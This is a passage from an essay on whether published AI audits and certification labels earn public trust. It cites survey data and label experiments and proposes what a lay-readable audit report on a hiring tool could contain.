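All of these answers are predictions about how people would feel. Reported trust is now low. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on 3,152 adults surveyed in June, found that trust in AI itself was low and largely unchanged over the year. Neither survey shows whether audits earn trust, because most people have probably never seen one.

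Government testing would not automatically earn public trust. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. The Next Web (2026) reports that 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a reversal in which Democrats became more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. If attitudes to official testers depend on which party is in power, a change of president could alter the testers' credibility even if their work stayed the same.

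Whether audits earn public trust also varies between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

### Experiments with labels

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) examined how people react to labels through interviews with 12 people and a survey of another 302. Labels increased participants' trust in AI and their willingness to use it in the study's scenarios, especially where the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well a model performs.

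Later results conflict. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) notes that Wischnewski and colleagues found no evidence that labels increased trust in AI. They suggested that labels help most with moderately trustworthy systems and do little for very good or very bad ones. In research on online shopping, Kim and colleagues first found that labels had no effect on trust, but years later found a strong effect. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) mentions that one earlier null result may have occurred simply because participants did not recognise or understand the label.

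A single word can influence people even when it gives no information about the product. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people online read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then judge three imaginary situations involving AI in cars and answer questions about the technology. The word "trustworthy" had no significant effect on how they judged the situations, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

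Labels can also lose people's trust. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) studied labels that mark images as AI-generated, a different task from certifying a product. Trust in the labels depended partly on who applied them and how, and it was fragile if participants came across mistakes. If a certified product fails publicly, people might similarly lose trust in the certifier's other certificates, including those it issued carefully.

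Neither Scharowski's participants nor Dorsch and Deroy's had to tell a good audit from a weak one. To test whether people can, researchers could describe a hiring tool that had passed an audit to four groups. The audit would be thorough for two groups and narrow for the other two, and within each pair the tool would be sound for one group and faulty for the other. Suppose average trust before reading the report was 50 out of 100. If it rose to 65 in every group, the audits would have raised trust without helping people judge the tool. If it rose to 65 after the thorough audit and stayed near 50 after the narrow one, readers would have noticed the difference in quality. The researchers would also need to include failed audits, because O'Neill asks people to refuse trust as well as to give it.

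### Misleading seals and misleading failures

If people cannot tell good audits from weak ones, publishing more results could leave them worse informed. Failures in other industries give this view some support. Enron's auditors approved accounts that hid the company's real condition, and credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to investments that collapsed in 2008. O'Neill adds that the sellers of some of those investments relied on buyers not understanding them, and that eventually the banks did not understand the investments either.

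A seal can even be a sign that a firm is less trustworthy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites certified by TRUSTe, a well-known privacy certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. TRUSTe did little checking, so its seal was easy to get, and less trustworthy sites had more reason to want it. An easily obtained AI certificate could also attract less trustworthy firms, which would make audit-washing common among those certified.

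Published failures can mislead in the opposite direction, because a more thorough auditor finds more faults. Suppose two vendors' tools each have ten faults, and a careful audit of one finds eight while a quick audit of the other finds two. If both vendors publish, the one that commissioned the careful audit looks four times worse. A vendor with no audit looks better still. METR was able to publicly criticise Anthropic's risk reports partly because Anthropic let it read them in full, and a developer that shares nothing avoids that kind of criticism.

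O'Neill also observes that newspapers use striking cases of misconduct to suggest that a whole profession is untrustworthy, but don't report good work. A reader who sees only the audits with the worst findings may wrongly conclude that every hiring tool discriminates.

These are strong objections to bare seals and simple counts of faults, but much weaker reasons for secrecy, since people who see no findings will still form opinions from adverts, headlines and their feelings about technology companies. O'Neill rejects separating the two audiences, with "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". A better answer is to publish enough about each audit for readers to see how thoroughly the auditor looked for faults.

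### A report that a lay reader can judge

Most readers cannot repeat an audit, but they can check whether it addressed the question they care about. The table shows what a public report on the warehouse company's tool might contain, using the earlier example of 200 male and 200 female applicants. The other details are invented.

| Part of the report | What the reader needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
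| Scope | Which system, version, people and dates the auditor examined | Version 3 of the shortlisting tool, for 400 people who applied in March |
| Exclusions | What the auditor left out, and why | Disability, because the company had no data, and whether high scorers turn out to be good workers |
| Payer | Who chose and paid the auditor, and any other ties | The vendor chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee of $40,000, and it buys no other services from the firm |
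| Access | What the auditor could see, and who selected it | All applications and scores, but no source code, and only engineers whom the vendor picked |
| Findings | The result, its uncertainty and what it means | The tool shortlisted 60 men and 42 women, a gap of 9 percentage points that could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 17.5 |
| Company's response | What will change, by when, and what the company refuses to do | The vendor will retrain the tool by June and pay for a retest, but will not contact rejected applicants |

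The first page of an audit report should state both the main finding and what the audit did not check. "The tool shortlisted women at 70% of the men's rate, and we did not check whether it picks good workers" is harder to misuse than the same two facts 40 pages apart. The technical evidence can go in an appendix for experts who want to check the calculation.

Disclosing who paid for an audit helps readers less than it might seem to, as the experiment with jars of coins showed. The audit report could also include more concrete details, such as whether the vendor saw a draft, what changes it requested, and which of those the auditor accepted.

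The company's response needs a date and a named person or body to check it. Otherwise, "we take these findings seriously" would be enough to meet the requirement. Even a refusal can be informative, as X's reply to FTI shows. A later update should record whether the company did what it promised, since the first report can only describe its intentions.

Auditors can also test the report before publishing it. They could give a draft to 20 people who have applied for warehouse jobs and ask what they learned from it about the tool. If 12 say that the tool chooses the best workers, the summary is misleading, even if every sentence in it is true, and the auditor should rewrite it. Applicants may also ask about something the audit left out, such as career breaks, while there is still time to examine it.
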